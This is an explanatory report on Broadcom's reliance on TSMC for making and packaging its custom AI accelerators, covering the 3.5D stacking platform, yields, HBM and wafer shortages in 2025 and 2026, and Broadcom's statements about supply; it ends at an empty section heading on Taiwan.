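# Broadcom's dependence on TSMC manufacturing and advanced packaging for AI chips

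## How Broadcom's AI chips are made, and how the reliance on TSMC arose

Broadcom, based in Palo Alto, California, designs semiconductors and sells infrastructure software. Its AI business consists mainly of networking chips, which move data around a data centre, and custom accelerators, which do the arithmetic of AI models. Each custom accelerator, which Broadcom calls an XPU, is tailored to one customer's workloads. Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the customers.

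Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the AI chips that Broadcom designs, and joins them to memory in a finished package. TSMC is the largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Relying on a foundry is normal in the industry, and TSMC works for Broadcom's competitors too. But Broadcom could not quickly move much of this work elsewhere, because of how the chips are built.

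### From a customer's architecture to a design TSMC can make

OpenAI's Jalapeño, unveiled in June 2026, is a useful example because the companies have described who did what. It is an accelerator for inference, the running of a trained model to answer users' queries. OpenAI designed it around the models and serving software it expects to run. It credits Broadcom and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, with helping to turn the design into a product, from chip implementation to boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) describes a similar division, in which OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed knowledge of connectivity and other areas. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a commentary from the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, gives Broadcom more credit and treats the chip as a joint development.

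A chip's architecture sets how many arithmetic units it has, how much memory sits next to them and how data travels between them. Before a factory can make the chip, Broadcom's engineers have to do the physical design, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire and checks that signals arrive on time and that the chip does not overheat. For much of this work they use circuit blocks that Broadcom already owns. Broadcom's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator for the year to 2 November 2025, lists processor cores, high-bandwidth memory and serializer/deserializer circuits among the components customers can integrate on its custom platform. Serializer/deserializer circuits combine many parallel signals into a few very fast ones to send between chips.

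Physical design ends at tape-out, when the designers hand the final layout to the foundry. Jalapeño reached tape-out in nine months. A high-performance chip on a leading-edge process usually takes two to three years, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Tom's Hardware gives a range of one and a half to two years, and says that OpenAI's use of its own models on parts of the design and Broadcom's reuse of logic across customers' chips can shorten the work.

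### Wafers, and the limit on the size of a die

TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3 nm process, as TechInsights notes. "3 nm" is the name of a process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, and no longer measures any particular feature on the chip. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and cuts the wafer into separate dies.

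The lithography machine that prints each layer exposes one rectangle at a time. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Announces 2x Reticle CoWoS For Next-Gen 5nm HPC Applications* gives the largest possible rectangle, called the reticle limit, as 26 mm by 33 mm, or 858 mm². No single die can exceed this limit. Jalapeño's die is already about that size, according to Tom's Hardware. A wafer fits about 60 dies of this size, and some will not work.

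Losses from defects grow with die area. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is roughly e^(−*AD*). At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 42% of dies at the reticle limit would have no defects, compared with about 65% of dies half that size. Designers can make some flawed dies usable by building in spare units. Even so, a company that wants more computing power than one die can hold has good reason to put several dies in the same package.

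### Memory, the interposer and final assembly

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor must fetch the model's weights from memory. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this idle time by stacking memory dies vertically and placing the stack right beside the processor. HotHardware describes Jalapeño as an unusually large compute element with HBM next to it to keep the cores supplied with data and limit data movement. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM.

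HBM is fast because each stack sends data over many lines in parallel. Stacks have had 1,024 data lines for most of HBM's history, and the newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048. With six or eight stacks around a processor, many thousands of wires must cross a gap of a few millimetres, far more than the board inside an ordinary chip package can carry. An interposer, a thin layer traditionally made of silicon, has wiring fine enough to make these connections between dies that sit side by side on top of it.

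TSMC assembles these parts using a method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), named for the order of its steps. TSMC first bonds the processor dies and memory stacks to interposers that are still part of a wafer. It then cuts the wafer and mounts each piece on a substrate, a board that connects the piece's dense wiring to the more widely spaced wiring of the circuit board below. Engineers call this side-by-side arrangement 2.5D packaging. Since 2024, Broadcom has also offered a version that stacks processor dies on top of one another. Components are tested before and after assembly because one bad die can ruin a package containing several expensive stacks of good memory.

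More companies take part in the last steps of production than in the first. Broadcom names TSMC, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, Foxconn, Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries for assembly and testing, but does not say which of them handle AI chips. Celestica then builds the racks for Jalapeño.

### How the reliance arose

Broadcom owns factories in Colorado, Pennsylvania and Singapore. They make specialised products whose manufacturing processes Broadcom wants to protect, such as radio filters for phones and lasers for fibre-optic links. For CMOS, the transistor technology of practically all processors, Broadcom uses outside foundries because it considers standard CMOS a commodity process. That reasoning fits a 3 nm accelerator badly, since hardly any company can make one, though it may hold for a set-top box chip on an old node.

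The policy has kept Broadcom's capital spending low. In the quarter to 2 August 2026, the company spent $0.5 billion on capital equipment and property against revenue of $29.6 billion (Broadcom, 2026), while TSMC pays for the leading-edge factories.

Broadcom entered AI chips by helping Google develop several generations of its tensor processing unit (TPU), the custom accelerator that Google has used in its data centres since 2015. StorageNewsletter calls the relationship long-standing and reports that it now extends through 2031. By 2017, Broadcom was also building a library of AI circuit designs for TSMC's processes. TSMC's chronology of CoWoS lists Broadcom's announcement that year of 7 nm circuit blocks, already proven in silicon, for deep-learning and networking chips.

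The two companies' work on packaging became public on 3 March 2020, when TSMC (2020) announced an enlarged CoWoS interposer that it had developed with Broadcom. The interposer measured about 1,700 mm², twice the reticle limit. It could hold several processor dies and up to six HBM stacks, with up to 96 GB of memory. Its bandwidth of up to 2.7 terabytes per second was 2.7 times that of TSMC's 2016 version.

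Customers wanted the larger interposer because it has room for more memory stacks, which together supply data faster. At 2.7 terabytes per second, a processor can read all 96 GB about 28 times a second. If a model fills the memory and uses every weight for every token, it can produce at most roughly 28 tokens a second for a single user, however fast the arithmetic. Each stack supplies about 450 gigabytes per second of the total, so adding stacks or speeding them up raises that limit.

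The reticle limit also applies to interposers. To get around this, TSMC in effect makes two interposers next to each other on a wafer and stitches their wiring together, according to AnandTech's *TSMC & Broadcom Develop 1,700 mm2 CoWoS Interposer*. The first product to use the method was to be a Broadcom processor for high-performance computing, made on TSMC's 5 nm process.

In 2020, Broadcom defined the arrangement of the dies, interposer and memory, and TSMC developed the manufacturing process, including the stitching. This division of work matters more for the later dependence than the record size. It gave Broadcom an early say in what the packaging could do, but TSMC kept the ability to make it. From then on, Broadcom needed TSMC to assemble its largest designs as well as to make the wafers. The packages have kept growing, and TSMC has planned to qualify an interposer of up to nine reticles,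 with 12 stacks of HBM4, in 2027, according to APH Networks' *TSMC 'Super Carrier' CoWoS interposer gets bigger*.

### What Broadcom buys, and on what terms

In fiscal 2025, TSMC made about 95% of the wafers that Broadcom obtained from contract manufacturers. In its quarterly filing, Broadcom reported the same share for the six months to 3 May 2026.

The 95% figure covers every wafer Broadcom outsources, including those for Wi-Fi chips, disk-drive controllers and broadband modems as well as AI chips. It excludes wafers from Broadcom's own factories and counts wafers regardless of price. A 3 nm wafer costs several times as much as one made on an old node. If the remaining 5% are mostly older types, which seems likely, TSMC's share of Broadcom's spending on wafers is higher than 95%, and its share of the accelerators is probably close to 100%.

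Broadcom's purchase terms are loose given how much it depends on TSMC. It buys substantially all of its manufacturing services by purchase order, with no minimum quantities, and generally has no long-term capacity commitments from its manufacturers. TSMC could prioritize other customers, or be required to, and could reduce or stop deliveries at short notice. It has raised its prices to Broadcom before and may do so again.

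Broadcom also benefits from having no obligation to take a fixed number of wafers every year. A custom accelerator has one buyer, and if that buyer cancels, Broadcom may be unable to sell the chips to anyone else. A fixed commitment would make such a cancellation more expensive. Broadcom also has some influence as a customer, since it believes its orders take up a meaningful part of TSMC's total capacity. But neither advantage entitles it to wafers when TSMC has more orders than it can fill.

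In its annual report, Broadcom said it needed manufacturing capacity and critical components from its contract manufacturers. In its filing for the period to May 2026, it added packaging capacity to those needs and now listed memory chips first among its materials. Its five largest materials suppliers accounted for about two-thirds of its materials purchases in fiscal 2025 and more than three-quarters in the first half of fiscal 2026. Broadcom generally buys from these suppliers through purchase orders also, and some of the five are the only source of what they sell.

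### Why a design cannot simply move

Broadcom designs most of its products for a specific manufacturing process, typically at a single factory or foundry. It says that qualifying a new manufacturer and reaching an acceptable yield there is a lengthy and often expensive process that may not succeed.

Moving a chip design from TSMC to another foundry is difficult because each foundry has its own rules for how close wires may run and its own models of how its transistors behave. A layout for TSMC's 3 nm process is therefore useless at Samsung or Intel, even on a node with a similar name. Broadcom could keep the customer's architecture, and software could redo much of the ordinary logic, though engineers would still have to check it. Circuitry that handles fast signals, such as the serializer/deserializers and the memory interfaces, would be harder to move because specialists tune it to a particular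 process and then prove it on test chips. Broadcom would have to extensively rebuild the library of circuit designs that lets it work quickly at TSMC before it was much help elsewhere, and would have to re-engineer the package as well.

The design must then go through another tape-out, test wafers, a period of poor yields and the customer's approval. Jalapeño shows roughly how long this takes. It reached tape-out in nine months, which was exceptionally quick and relied on blocks that Broadcom already had. OpenAI was testing chips in June 2026, yet in August it still expected only a limited number of systems that year and greater capacity in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Moving a chip to another foundry would probably take well over a year. That is too slow to help in a sudden shortage, though a company could plan the move a generation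 ahead.

### How much revenue is exposed

Broadcom got $16.7 billion of its $29.6 billion revenue, or about 56%, from AI semiconductors in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. The share was about a third a year earlier, based on the growth rates in the same results. The AI figure includes networking chips, so accelerators alone account for less than 56%.

However, 56% understates Broadcom's exposure to TSMC, because its other semiconductors also depend heavily on outside wafers. All its semiconductors made up 70% of revenue, though some of that comes from Broadcom's own factories. The remaining 30% is the infrastructure software business, which hardly needs wafers.

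Broadcom last reported results for the August quarter, and EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026) gives 9 December 2026 as the date for the next results. For the quarter to 1 November, Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $21.7 billion out of total revenue of $34.8 billion, which would raise the AI share to 62%.

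## Broadcom's 3.5D packaging, from its 2024 launch to 2026

Placing dies side by side gets around the reticle limit, but the size of the interposer limits how many dies fit. Electronic Design's *Broadcom Bets on 3.5D Packaging Technology to Build Bigger AI Chips* (2025) reports that the largest 2.5D packages at the start of 2025 held up to 2,500 mm² of processor silicon and eight HBM stacks. That much processor silicon equals roughly three dies at the reticle limit. A chip designer who wanted more could wait for TSMC to make larger interposers or stack some dies on top of others. Stacking also shortens the wires, which saves power because moving signals across a large interposer uses a fair amount of it.

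In December 2024, Broadcom announced eXtreme Dimension System in Package (XDSiP), a platform for stacked designs. Broadcom calls the packaging 3.5D because it combines 3D stacking with the side-by-side arrangement of 2.5D. The largest version can hold more than 6,000 mm² of silicon and 12 HBM stacks.

### How the stacking works

Broadcom's engineers start by splitting the chip into several dies. The arithmetic circuits go on compute dies, which benefit most from the newest process node. Cache memory (SRAM) and the circuits that communicate with HBM and other chips shrink little from one node to the next, so it makes sense to put them on separate dies made with an older, cheaper process.

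TSMC makes the dies and joins them in pairs or larger groups. A die's transistors sit near one surface, under layers of metal wiring, and engineers call the wiring side its face. In older face-to-back stacking, both dies face the same way, and signals between them travel through the silicon of the lower die in vertical copper channels called through-silicon vias. These vias are large compared with transistors, so designers cannot fit many into a crowded part of the chip. In face-to-face stacking, TSMC turns one die over so that the two sets of wiring meet and signals cross directly.

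TSMC joins the dies with hybrid copper bonding. It polishes both surfaces flat and presses them together under heat, so the copper pads and surrounding insulation bond directly. Conventional stacking uses tiny solder bumps, which have typically been about 40 micrometres apart, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). Without solder, the pads can be much closer. A square grid has 625 connections per square millimetre when their centres are 40 micrometres apart, and about 12,300 when they are 9 micrometres apart.

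Face-to-face stacking still needs some through-silicon vias. The lower die's wiring faces up, away from the interposer, so power and outside signals must pass through its silicon to reach either die. The lower die therefore has to use a process for which TSMC offers these vias.

TSMC then places the completed stack on a CoWoS interposer next to the HBM, as it would a single large die. Broadcom can add more dies at the edges of the package to link it to other chips in the data centre.

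### How 6,000 mm² fits on a smaller interposer

The platform's largest interposer is about 5.5 times the reticle limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs*. At 858 mm² per reticle, that comes to 4,719 mm². The package can hold over 6,000 mm² of silicon because a die stacked on another takes up no extra space on the interposer.

The memory also takes up space. If an HBM stack covers roughly 120 mm², 12 of them occupy about 1,400 mm² and leave 3,300 mm² for processor dies, or 6,600 mm² across two full layers. So if the 6,000 mm² excludes memory, a package with all 12 HBM stacks can reach it only if nearly every processor die has another above or below it.

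Broadcom announced this maximum before TSMC was mass-producing interposers of that size. TSMC (2026) said in April 2026 that 5.5-reticle CoWoS was in production.

The lead design that Broadcom described in December 2024 was much smaller than the maximum, with four compute dies, one input/output (I/O) die and six HBM stacks. According to Electronic Design, the four compute dies sit together on one large I/O die. That I/O die cannot exceed 858 mm², so unless the compute dies overhang it, the stack contains at most about 1,700 mm² of silicon. Some 2.5D packages already held more, so this design's main advantages would be shorter connections and less use of the most expensive process.

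### What Broadcom claims for it

At the launch, Broadcom claimed that face-to-face stacking provides seven times as many signal connections in a given area as face-to-back stacking, and that the interfaces between stacked dies use a tenth of the power of those between dies side by side. The packaging specialist Phil Garrou lists both claims in 3D InCites. Broadcom gave no test conditions for either and did not identify the chips it had compared, the processes they used or the speed at which they exchanged data.

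The density claim is the easier one to believe because it follows mostly from pad spacing. Tom's Hardware's later *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today* gives about 14,000 signals per square millimetre for face-to-face stacking and 1,500 for a real face-to-back design, a slightly higher ratio of about nine.

Broadcom's claim that the interfaces use much less power is also plausible. A vertical connection between two touching dies doesn't need circuits strong enough to drive a signal along the comparatively long wire across an interposer. The size of the reduction depends on which side-by-side link Broadcom used for comparison. The claim also covers only the interfaces, so if they accounted for 10% of a chip's power, cutting their consumption by 90% would save 9% of the total.

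### Heat and yield

The cooler sits on top of the package, so heat from a lower die has to escape through the die above it. Each die also warms its neighbours. At the launch, Tom's Hardware reported that Broadcom proposed stacking one logic die on another, which would put two strong sources of heat together. In its 2026 article on TSMC's roadmap, it reported that Broadcom and Fujitsu had avoided this in their first product because of the heat, and had put processor cores on top of cache memory instead. It was still unclear when any TSMC customer would stack logic on logic.

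Heat can also warp a package, because its materials expand at different rates. Broadcom argues that stacking reduces warping by making the interposer smaller. But faults are harder to trace inside a stack than in side-by-side dies.

Each additional bond can also fail and waste good silicon. If 98% of bonds succeeded, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that all four bonds in a package would succeed is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. Max Cherney of Reuters reported in February 2026 that Broadcom's engineers were working on chips with as many as eight stacks of two dies each. At the same success rate, the chance that all eight bonds would succeed is about 85%.

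If four compute dies share one I/O die, a single bad bond can ruin all five. When each compute die is bonded to its own partner die instead, TSMC can discard a bad pair before it reaches the interposer and use another. This limits the loss to about 2% of the pairs and wastes no HBM.

Splitting the chip into smaller dies also recovers some of the yield. At the illustrative defect density used earlier, about 81% of dies a quarter the size of the reticle limit would have no defects, compared with 42% of full-size dies. To benefit, TSMC has to test the dies before bonding and use only the good ones. It can do this by placing dies individually on a wafer, though this is slower than bonding two whole wafers and cutting them up afterwards. Whole-wafer bonding joins the defective dies too, and requires the dies on both wafers to be the same size.

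TSMC has reported yields above 98% for its 5.5-reticle CoWoS, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026). That is encouraging for the side-by-side stage, but a 3.5D package can also fail during bonding. With the illustrative 92% yield for four bonds, the combined yield would be about 90%.

### Fujitsu's Monaka and the accelerators still to come

At the launch, Broadcom said it had more than five 3.5D products in development and that production shipments would start in February 2026. On 26 February 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced that it had begun shipping the first, a 2 nm processor for the Japanese company Fujitsu. Broadcom had kept to its date, but Cherney described the chips as engineering samples for testing the design. At the time, Fujitsu planned to start production later in 2026, but by August it expected the processor to arrive in 2027,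 according to ServeTheHome's *Fujitsu's Arm-based Monaka Data Center CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

The processor, called Monaka, is a general-purpose CPU for data centres, not an AI accelerator. It has 144 cores spread over four compute dies. Some early reports gave 288, which is the total for a server with two processors. Each compute die sits face to face on its own cache die, and a separate I/O die handles communication with memory and other devices. TSMC makes the compute dies on a 2 nm process and the rest on 5 nm. The 2 nm dies make up less than 30% of the silicon.

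Monaka uses 12 channels of DDR5, the ordinary server memory that sits outside the processor's package, instead of HBM. Its predecessor, the A64FX, used HBM (Fujitsu, 2023). Monaka is therefore a real test of hybrid bonding and of putting bonded stacks on an interposer, but it does not test how well the platform works with HBM beside the stacks, the arrangement the AI customers need.

Monaka is also fairly easy to cool. Fujitsu plans versions that draw 350 and 500 watts, while large AI accelerators can draw 1,000 watts or more. Fujitsu says Monaka runs at about 30% lower voltage than similar designs. Switching power varies with the square of the voltage, so this cuts switching power roughly in half at a given speed. Accelerators that have to run as fast as possible have less room to lower their voltage.

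Broadcom said in February that accelerators for its other customers would start shipping in the second half of 2026. It told Reuters that it expected two more stacked products in that period, samples of another three in 2027, and sales of at least one million stacked chips by 2027. A Broadcom executive said nearly all of its customers were adopting the technology.

As of early December 2026, Broadcom does not appear to have announced shipments of either of the two products. They may have shipped without an announcement, since a customer may want to keep its chip secret. OpenAI's Jalapeño is probably not one of the two products, because it has a single large compute die.

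### Whose technology it is

TSMC does all the main manufacturing steps, including the bonding. Tom's Hardware judged at the launch that the bonding was probably a version of SoIC-X, one of TSMC's 3D stacking technologies. Its later article states that Monaka uses TSMC's face-to-face stacking.

Broadcom's own contribution is in the design. Besides its usual physical design work, it works out with the customer how to divide the chip. It also has a method for lining up the power, clock and signal connections across the bond, and experience in testing the finished stack. A customer would struggle to replace these skills quickly. But Broadcom does not have exclusive use of the bonding process. Apple's M5 Pro also uses face-to-face SoIC-X, according to TechInsights' *Fabs Unpacked*.

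On balance, the platform makes Broadcom more dependent on TSMC. With a 2.5D design, Broadcom could in principle buy dies from TSMC and have another company place them on an interposer. Leaving TSMC is harder with stacked dies, because the bonding pads are part of each die's layout and have to match the pads on the other die and suit TSMC's process. To move either die to another foundry, Broadcom would probably have to redesign both and find a company able and willing to bond them.

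TSMC's schedule also limits which dies Broadcom can stack. TSMC expects through-silicon vias for its 3 nm process only around 2027, and plans to offer stacking of 2 nm dies on other 2 nm dies by 2028. Monaka's use of 5 nm for the lower dies is consistent with this schedule, although cost was a reason too.

Stacking reduces some of Broadcom's demand on TSMC. A design like Monaka uses less 2 nm silicon than a chip made entirely on that process, and stacked dies need less interposer area than the same dies side by side. These savings could matter when capacity is short. But TSMC also makes the 5 nm dies and performs the extra bonding step.

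Giving up on stacking would not end Broadcom's dependence on TSMC either. TSMC plans to produce a 14-reticle CoWoS package in 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. A customer worried about heat could spread its dies over that larger area, but it would still be buying from TSMC.

Alternatives to TSMC are at an early stage. Intel began shipping a server processor with its own hybrid bonding in the first half of 2026, so TSMC is not the only company that can do this work. Broadcom is also investing in packaging outside TSMC. The board of Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging company, has approved a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore, with a planned investment of $400 million (Han, 2026, *Powertech and Broadcom expand AI ASIC push with US$400M Singapore FOPLP venture*). The venture will build capacity for panel-level packaging, which assembles chips on large rectangular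 panels instead of round wafers. Panel-level packaging might eventually take over some side-by-side assembly, but it is not a substitute for bonding dies face to face.

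## Shortages of wafers, packaging and memory in 2025 and 2026

An accelerator needs processor dies, HBM and time on a packaging line, and a shortage of any one of them limits how many Broadcom can ship. In early 2025, packaging was the scarcest of the three. Memory supply tightened later that year, and by March 2026 TSMC was also short of 3 nm wafers.

### How the tightest constraint moved

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made on 3 to 5 nm processes). Google's share includes the TPUs that Broadcom develops.

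To get these figures, Epoch AI used company revenue and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips were sold. It then calculated how much wafer area, memory and packaging each chip needed, allowing for production losses, and divided the totals by estimates of world supply. Mistakes about prices or product mix affect the results. A related Epoch AI dataset gives 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic, so the contrast between logic and both packaging and memory is more reliable than any single percentage.

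AI chips are the main use for CoWoS and HBM, so their designers would take most of the supply even when it was plentiful, and their high share does not prove a shortage. It does mean they had few other buyers to outbid. Phone and computer chips used far more of the logic wafers, and TSMC could in principle shift some of those wafers to AI chips.

The quarterly estimates show the constraint moving from CoWoS packaging to HBM. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the designers' share stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025.

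Nvidia accounted for most of the growth in HBM purchases in 2025, because its newer chips carry much more HBM and it was also building up stock. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's HBM purchases rose from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion. That left about $11 billion of HBM for all other buyers, including Google, not much more than the year before. Chinese companies had bought much of the 2024 supply before US export controls cut them off, which left more of the 2025 supply for the remaining buyers.

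By early 2026, AI companies could no longer count on spare logic wafers. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) described TSMC's 3 nm capacity in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* as one of the biggest constraints on AI, if not the biggest. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models TSMC's output and the demand for it. In their model, AI accounts for just under 60% of 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

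The difference between 12% and 60% partly reflects what each group counted. Epoch AI included 5 nm wafers, which outnumbered 3 nm ones, and counted only the four designers' accelerators. SemiAnalysis looked at 3 nm alone and added networking chips and the CPUs that work alongside accelerators. Still, demand for 3 nm jumped because Nvidia and Amazon moved their main accelerators to it while Google greatly increased its TPU orders. Broadcom also needs 3 nm wafers for its own Tomahawk 6 networking chip, so its products compete with each other for supply.

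TSMC could not add capacity quickly because it has to build cleanrooms before it can install more equipment, and its capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected demand to exceed supply for two years and thought extra wafers would most likely come from phone makers. If phone makers gave up 5% of their 437,000 3-nanometer wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 300,000 more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. If they gave up 25%, it could make about 1.5 million more, provided that enough memory and packaging were available.

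Chiam and colleagues thought CoWoS was becoming less of a problem, since TSMC had little reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not supply. But in September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS was still in short supply, as was 3 nm and 2 nm capacity. Supply-chain sources told Chen that Nvidia and Apple had the largest allocations and that Amazon had recently gained more 3 nm capacity.

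### Broadcom's share of packaging

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so outsiders rely on analysts' figures. Epoch AI uses figures of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity grows steadily between those dates, TSMC can process about one million CoWoS wafers in 2026.

JP Morgan estimated that Broadcom used 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, about 15% of the roughly 645,000 wafers implied by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs is lower, at 81,000 wafers, or 13%. JP Morgan may have included chips that Broadcom develops for other customers, such as Meta, but it has not published its method.

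Outside estimates for 2026 also put Broadcom at roughly 15%, or about 150,000 wafers. Google's share is becoming a less reliable guide to Broadcom's because MediaTek, another chip designer, is developing one version of the eighth-generation TPU.

The number of packages Broadcom gets from those wafers depends on the size of the interposer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², so it can hold at most 28 interposers of 2,500 mm², or 14 of 4,719 mm², the largest size for which Broadcom designed its stacked-die platform. In practice, fewer fit because rectangular interposers leave unused space around the edge of a round wafer. If the interposers are square and sit in a regular grid, 21 of the smaller size fit, or 9 of the larger.

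| Interposer area | Limit by area | Squares that fit in a grid | Packages from 150,000 wafers, before defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 mm² | 28 | 21 | 3.15 million |
| 4,719 mm² | 14 | 9 | 1.35 million |

An interposer that is 89% larger therefore cuts the number of packages by more than half. If Broadcom's customers move to larger packages, TSMC's CoWoS capacity has to grow considerably just to supply the same number of chips. The larger packages hold more silicon and memory, so total computing power falls less than the number of units.

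### Memory supply and its effect on margins

HBM output is hard to expand because HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory for the same amount of data. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4. The general memory shortage had also made ordinary memory about as profitable as HBM, or more so, so makers had less reason to switch production to HBM. Customers who wanted extra HBM would probably have to pay more, especially in 2027 contracts.

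Nvidia wanted HBM4 that transferred about 11 gigabits per second on each data line. In March 2026, SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to that target than Micron. A customer that could accept slower memory would have had more choice of supplier. Broadcom has to buy from at least one of these three companies, but Tan did not name its suppliers when he discussed HBM with investors in September.

Some HBM4 also depends on TSMC. Each stack sits on a base die, which contains the circuits that connect the memory to the processor. SK Hynix has TSMC make this die, while Samsung uses its own foundry. Micron makes its own for HBM4 but plans to use TSMC for the next version, HBM4E. A disruption at TSMC could reduce the supply of memory as well as processors, though Samsung's memory would be less affected.

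More expensive memory also lowers Broadcom's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after production costs. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $35 to make, for a margin of 65%. If Broadcom adds $20 of memory and raises the price by the same amount, its profit is still $65, but its margin falls to 54%.

Broadcom's gross margin was 75% in the quarter to 2 August 2026, and the company forecast 73% for the next quarter, compared with 78% a year earlier. Chief financial officer Amie Thuener attributed the decline to a higher share of custom accelerators and the growing amount of memory in them, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the September earnings call. Thuener first gave the chip division's margin as 76% but later corrected it to 67%.

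Memory explains only part of the expected two-point fall in gross margin. Software has a 94% gross margin, and its share of revenue was about to drop from 30% to 25%. If both divisions kept their margins, this shift alone would lower the company's gross margin to about 74%. The rest of the fall implies a chip gross margin of about 66%, one point lower than before. Broadcom expected an operating margin of about 66%, the same as a year earlier, because its revenue was growing much faster than its operating expenses.

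### What Broadcom said it had secured

In March 2026, Natarajan Ramachandran, a manager at Broadcom, warned that TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity. But chief executive Hock Tan told investors in March and June that Broadcom had secured its supply.

On 2 September, Tan forecast AI revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, up from an expected $58 billion in fiscal 2026. He said "we have secured the supply" for both years. He added that demand for 2027 was higher than the forecast and that Broadcom would try to get more supply. For 2028, he said the company had compared its supply of wafers, substrates and HBM with the data-centre sites its customers would have ready.

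"Secured" sounds firmer than the terms in Broadcom's annual report, which says the company generally has no long-term capacity commitments from its manufacturers. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and suppliers may have agreed to non-binding production plans. On the call, Tan did not say whether Broadcom had reserved capacity, paid in advance or relied on such plans. Without a contract, the assurance for fiscal 2028 depends largely on TSMC and the memory makers continuing to favour Broadcom for two years.

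TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported in November that some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance. If competitors do so and Broadcom does not, Broadcom could wait longer for capacity. It could afford to pay, as it had $24 billion in cash at the end of the August quarter.

The 2027 forecast is plausible given the expected supply of wafers. If AI's share of 3 nm output rises from just under 60% to 86%, AI companies will get about 45% more wafers even before TSMC adds capacity. Broadcom could achieve the rest of the doubling through new capacity, a larger share of the wafers or higher revenue per chip. Extra memory can raise revenue per chip without using more TSMC wafers. The forecast for 2028 is harder to check, because it depends on factories and allocations that could still change.

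Broadcom's inventory had roughly doubled in a year to $4.5 billion. Its forecasts for the next quarter imply chip production costs of about $8.9 billion, so the inventory would cover six to seven weeks. But Epoch AI assumes an accelerator enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships. Much of the inventory is therefore probably unfinished work, and would not sustain deliveries for long if TSMC stopped.

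Broadcom is also preparing to make substrates at a plant in Singapore. Tan said the plant would start in fiscal 2027 and relieve a key part of the supply bottleneck. When an analyst asked whether any customer would use the plant in place of CoWoS, Tan discussed only substrates. More substrates would help if a shortage of them is holding up finished packages, but they would not give Broadcom more 3 nm wafers or HBM. Broadcom expected capital spending to rise from $0.5 billion to $1.4 billion in the following quarter, partly because of the plant and factories for the lasers used in optical links.

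### Data-centre sites and the wafer shortage in December

Tan also had to judge how many chips customers could use. When an analyst asked whether land, power and buildings were the largest constraint, he said they were more than a big concern because they determined when new computing capacity would be available. He did not rank them above chips and memory, and said any of these could become the bottleneck at different times.

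The forecast appears to allow for long delays. Tan said customers' plans for fiscal 2027 and 2028 totaled about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by power draw, and that "somewhat less" would probably be in operation by then. Later in the call, he put Broadcom's revenue at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the $345 billion in revenue forecast for those two years corresponds to only about 12 to 17 gigawatts. Either Broadcom expects much of the work to slip past 2028, or its revenue per gigawatt will be lower than Tan said.

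Broadcom could have more chips than its customers can use, and few other buyers for them, if the customers' data centers are late. If the data centers are ready on time, Broadcom will need more wafers than it has planned for, and TSMC had none to spare at the end of 2026.

In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, acknowledged that demand exceeded supply, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. On 4 December, Wei spoke at the groundbreaking for a new TSMC factory in Arizona, with the heads of Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm present. He jokingly blamed the shortage on makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, singling out the chief executives of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, according to Shilov (2026) in *'Remember his face'*. He also told his customers that he had no more wafers to give them. A few minutes later, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied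 that she could not leave the stage without asking for some, 凤凰网's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026) reported.

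## The concentration in Taiwan and the effort to spread production

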